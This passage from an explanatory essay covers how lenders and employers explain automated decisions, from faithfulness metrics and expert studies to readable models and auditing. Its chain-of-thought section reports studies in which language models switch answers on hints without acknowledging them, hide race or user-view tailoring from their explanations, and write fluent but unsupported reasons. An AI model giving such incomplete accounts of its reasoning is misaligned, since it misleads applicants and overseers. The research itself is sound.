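X can now check the figures and knows that correcting a mistake in the debt figure would not be enough to get the loan, which the second draft would have hidden. The letter still omits how the lender calculates postcode scores and why it considers them a fair basis for lending. It also omits the formula, so X can't work out every combination that would have led to approval. The letter doesn't guarantee the outcome of a future application, since the lender may have changed the network by then.

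A lender might want a numerical test that separates the second draft from the third, but the result depends on which test it picks. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two common ones. *Sufficiency* keeps only the inputs the explanation names and measures how far the score falls, so a small number is good. *Comprehensiveness* removes those inputs and again measures the fall, so a large number is good:

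sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named inputs)

For X, *s* is the score *r*, and Y's values can stand in for whatever the test removes.

| Reasons named | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Postcode | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Both | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

All three explanations get a perfect score for sufficiency, but the comprehensiveness test shows that two of them are incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them has to be justified by the setting. For adverse action notices, the ban on omitting a principal reason is a good argument for including the comprehensiveness test.

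They also examine a US bank's proposal for choosing reasons, which compares notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley value of the reasons they list. The legal setting supports some of the choices behind this procedure and leaves others open. X's case suggests one difficulty. With Y as the baseline, debt and postcode both score 0.5, so if the bank fixed the length at one reason, it would have to choose between them arbitrarily.

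### What legal experts found missing

State and colleagues asked their nine experts to judge explanations of a refused loan as a bank's legal adviser would. The bank's model was a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees, and it was right about 82% of the time. Each expert saw two refusals, one of a customer who really was a high risk and one of a customer who was not.

For both customers, the experts received a SHAP chart showing which inputs matter across all cases. They also received two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart for that customer, altered versions of the application that the model would have approved, and if-then rules for refusal and approval.

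The experts preferred explanations of the individual case. They complained that the general chart didn't refer to the customer. They asked for the customer's own data, the weight of each factor, the final risk percentage and information about the training data. Some wanted ordinary text instead of charts. They wanted to know much the same things whether or not the model had been right about the customer.

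The experts had mixed feelings about the altered applications. The applications let customers check that the bank had entered their data correctly and see what to improve, but one expert could not see how this would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The third letter to X has the same weakness. It discloses that the postcode counted, but X would need figures for many applicants to find out whether the postcode works as a substitute for ethnicity.

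This was a small study of an imaginary bank. State and colleagues contacted about 30 experts and do not claim that the answers are representative. They also assumed that the bank's explanations were truthful, so the experts judged only how useful the explanations were. The experts might well have liked "We refused your loan because of your debt", which is personal, short and free of charts, even if debt was not the real reason.

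### Letting a language model write the letter

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes two roles for a language model: a translator, which turns scores from a method such as SHAP into prose, and an autonomous explainer, which identifies the inputs that mattered without being given those scores. If the autonomous explainer never runs the loan network, its answer is only a guess. Because debt is such a familiar reason for refusing a loan, the guess might easily cite debt and leave out the postcode.

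Translation is safer, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that language models write fluently even when their input doesn't support the text, and that an unsupported reason can be more persuasive than the correct one. One precaution it describes is to give the model only a few top-ranked factors and tell it not to invent numbers. This makes invention less likely, but the letter will still omit any reason that isn't on the list.

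In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a well-worded refusal letter for an applicant in a German credit dataset whose estimated risk was 70%, above the 25% limit for approval. The letter named the length of the loan as the main reason and recommended a loan of closer to 18 months. It matched the SHAP scores perfectly, but those scores can't establish that an 18-month loan would have brought the risk below 25%. The lender should run its model with the shorter loan before sending such advice.

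### Asking a model for its own reasons

When a language model makes the decision itself, for example by screening job applications, asking it for an explanation is the quickest way to get one, but the explanation may be inaccurate or incomplete. Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 described the textbook method, which it had not used. More seriously, hiring models favoured some races without mentioning race in their explanations.

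Many newer models write out a *chain of thought*, a text in which they reason towards an answer before giving it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their method and repeats it with other models:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
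3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The six kinds of hint included an opinion from someone else, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had switched its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

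Young tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and did not clearly rise with model size. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

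A rejected applicant would normally see only the model's final answer, which is much less informative than its chain of thought. Young searched for words related to each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but a gap this large suggests that anyone investigating a decision should ask for the full chain of thought.

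The exact percentages are unreliable. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the main method puts DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%, and a second way of classifying the same responses gives 94.8%. Anthropic's figure was 39%, but Young used more explicit hints, and the model may also have changed. Young argues from such differences that a single figure is not an objective property of a model. It would be wrong to compare a 60% from one study with a 70% from another.

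*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a later test of 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models. An automated system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments. Anthropic had reported that some newer Claude models no longer followed such hints often enough for the test to work. In these experiments they still did, though less often than the older Claude models, especially when the hint was wrong. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

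All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. Some of the gap exists because a model may find the correct answer on its own on a second attempt. After the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint, the gap was still 19 points. For the newest commercial models, they could read only summaries of the reasoning, so those results are less certain.

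In real use, the information that influences a model's answer is rarely stated in the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's views, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and looked at cases where the answer followed those views. Every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring its answer when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models were also less likely to state it when they had to infer the views from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them more likely to state it. An employer's screening model would typically get CVs this way, as raw documents that a tool retrieves.

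There are two defences of stated reasoning. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning as a good reflection of what the model then does. Such reasoning helps predict the model's next action, but it can still omit something that influenced that action. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it doesn't help a lender much, because a notice that omits a principal reason breaks the rules even if the rest is faithful. An employer or lender can still treat the model's stated reasons as suggestions about what to test.

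### Choosing a model people can read

If nobody can find out how a network reaches its decisions, one option is not to use it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models whose structure people can read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives as examples short decision trees, short lists of rules, and models that add up a separate contribution from each input. The alternative is to explain a black box with a second model that approximates it, and the approximation can be wrong.

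The lender could do this without changing any decisions. An employee could apply the following rule by hand and reach exactly the same decisions as the loan network: "If debt above income is negative, count it as zero. Do the same with the postcode score. Refuse the loan if the two add up to 1 or more."

In practice, lenders that switch to a simpler model may lose accuracy. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, combinations of many decision trees dominate credit benchmarks, and their advantage over simple models such as logistic regression is large enough that institutions won't abandon them. A less accurate model also harms applicants, because it refuses more people who would have repaid.

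Rudin replies that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income and debt. Górski adds that, in research on banks, the banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, which conflicts with the claim that institutions won't give up the extra accuracy. Logistic regression is not the best readable model available, so a network that beats it may not beat the others. A lender can settle the question for its own customers by training a good readable model on its data and counting how many more mistakes it makes than the network. If the difference is small, the lender seems to have little reason to use a network it can't explain.

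This option is less useful to an employer that wants a system to read free text, because no simple rule can do that. Even with a readable model, someone has to write the letter. X's refusal would still have two sufficient reasons under the pencil-and-paper rule, and a careless employee could report only the debt.

### Testing behaviour instead

A lender can also report how the system responds to different inputs without explaining the mechanism. For X, four runs are enough to support the third letter: the original application, one with the debt lowered to 2, one with the postcode score lowered to 0, and one with both changes. Only the last leads to approval.

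*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model, so they changed them to "a" and "b" and left everything else alone. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the change and in 1 of 30 after it. An investigation with several such experiments cost about one or two dollars.

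They then tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the results. An AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and judged whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions. One likely reason is that the tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

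This is good evidence for running the experiment directly, but not evidence against patching. The researchers excluded patching because an agent that could change the model's activations might reproduce the result instead of predicting it.

Behavioural tests cover only the changes someone thinks to make. Two networks can pass the same tests and still treat an untested applicant differently, so a supervisor may want more than test results before accepting a claim about a system's general logic. This limitation matters less for X's letter, because its claims are only about changes the lender has tried.

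### Justifying the decision

An explanation can be accurate even when the decision it explains is unfair. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) report in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that the tax authorities' model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. A letter that accurately named nationality as a factor would have explained why a family was suspected without making the suspicion fair.

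Górski asks for justification because of gaps like this one. Judges must give reasons for their decisions, but they don't have to describe what happened in their brains. A court that relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should meet the same standard. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) is more pessimistic about explanations. It argues that a right to them is reassuring but misleading, because the statistical patterns in a model can't supply the kind of reasons that law requires. It concedes that explanations may help with audits, but argues that they can't be the legal basis for accountability. It proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", that ties transparency to justification.

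However, a justification can be persuasive without matching how the network reached its decision. A bank could defend refusing X by citing only the debt, and X would never learn that the postcode alone was also enough for a refusal. A US criminal case that Górski cites illustrates the risk. The courts let the makers of COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, keep its workings secret because there was a separate rationale for the decision, so the defendant was given reasons but could not check the score.

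A higher court can examine a judge's stated reasons and decide the case again, which gives people some protection even though those reasons may differ from the judge's real motives. A defender of justification could cite courts as a precedent, but X would get comparable protection only if an employee reconsidered the application without relying on the score. If the lender offers that, a justification can meet much of X's need for an explanation. Otherwise, X needs the technical explanation as well.

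Prajescu and Confalonieri propose combining the two. In *computational argumentation*, software represents a decision as arguments that support or defeat one another. X's refusal would rest on two arguments, one about debt and one about the postcode. Proving that the postcode score was wrong would defeat the postcode argument, but the debt argument would still support the refusal. X would see why winning that dispute was not enough to overturn the decision. The lender would still have to use the same reruns that support the letter to check that the arguments match what its network does.

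### Agreeing on how to audit

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prefer improving the evidence about mechanisms to doing without it. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

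They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticism that don't fit into ordinary papers. Practices that prove useful there would gradually become guidelines for auditors. Their early examples include testing methods on random networks, reporting cases where an explanation fails, and following up any correlation with an experiment that changes the model. They also want a record of the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, so an auditor can see what else is in doubt when one result fails. Biology and medicine have adopted comparable standards for reporting experiments and grading evidence.

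Auditors who share a method can also share its mistakes. If they all removed one component at a time, they would agree with each other and still miss both of X's reasons. Lan and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want the guidelines to stay open to revision, warn against treating a completed checklist as proof, and advise against relying on an audit system before people have tested it in practice. Such testing would take too long for a US lender with 30 days to notify an applicant, but supervisors who expect to read Annex IV files from December 2027 have time to take part in it.
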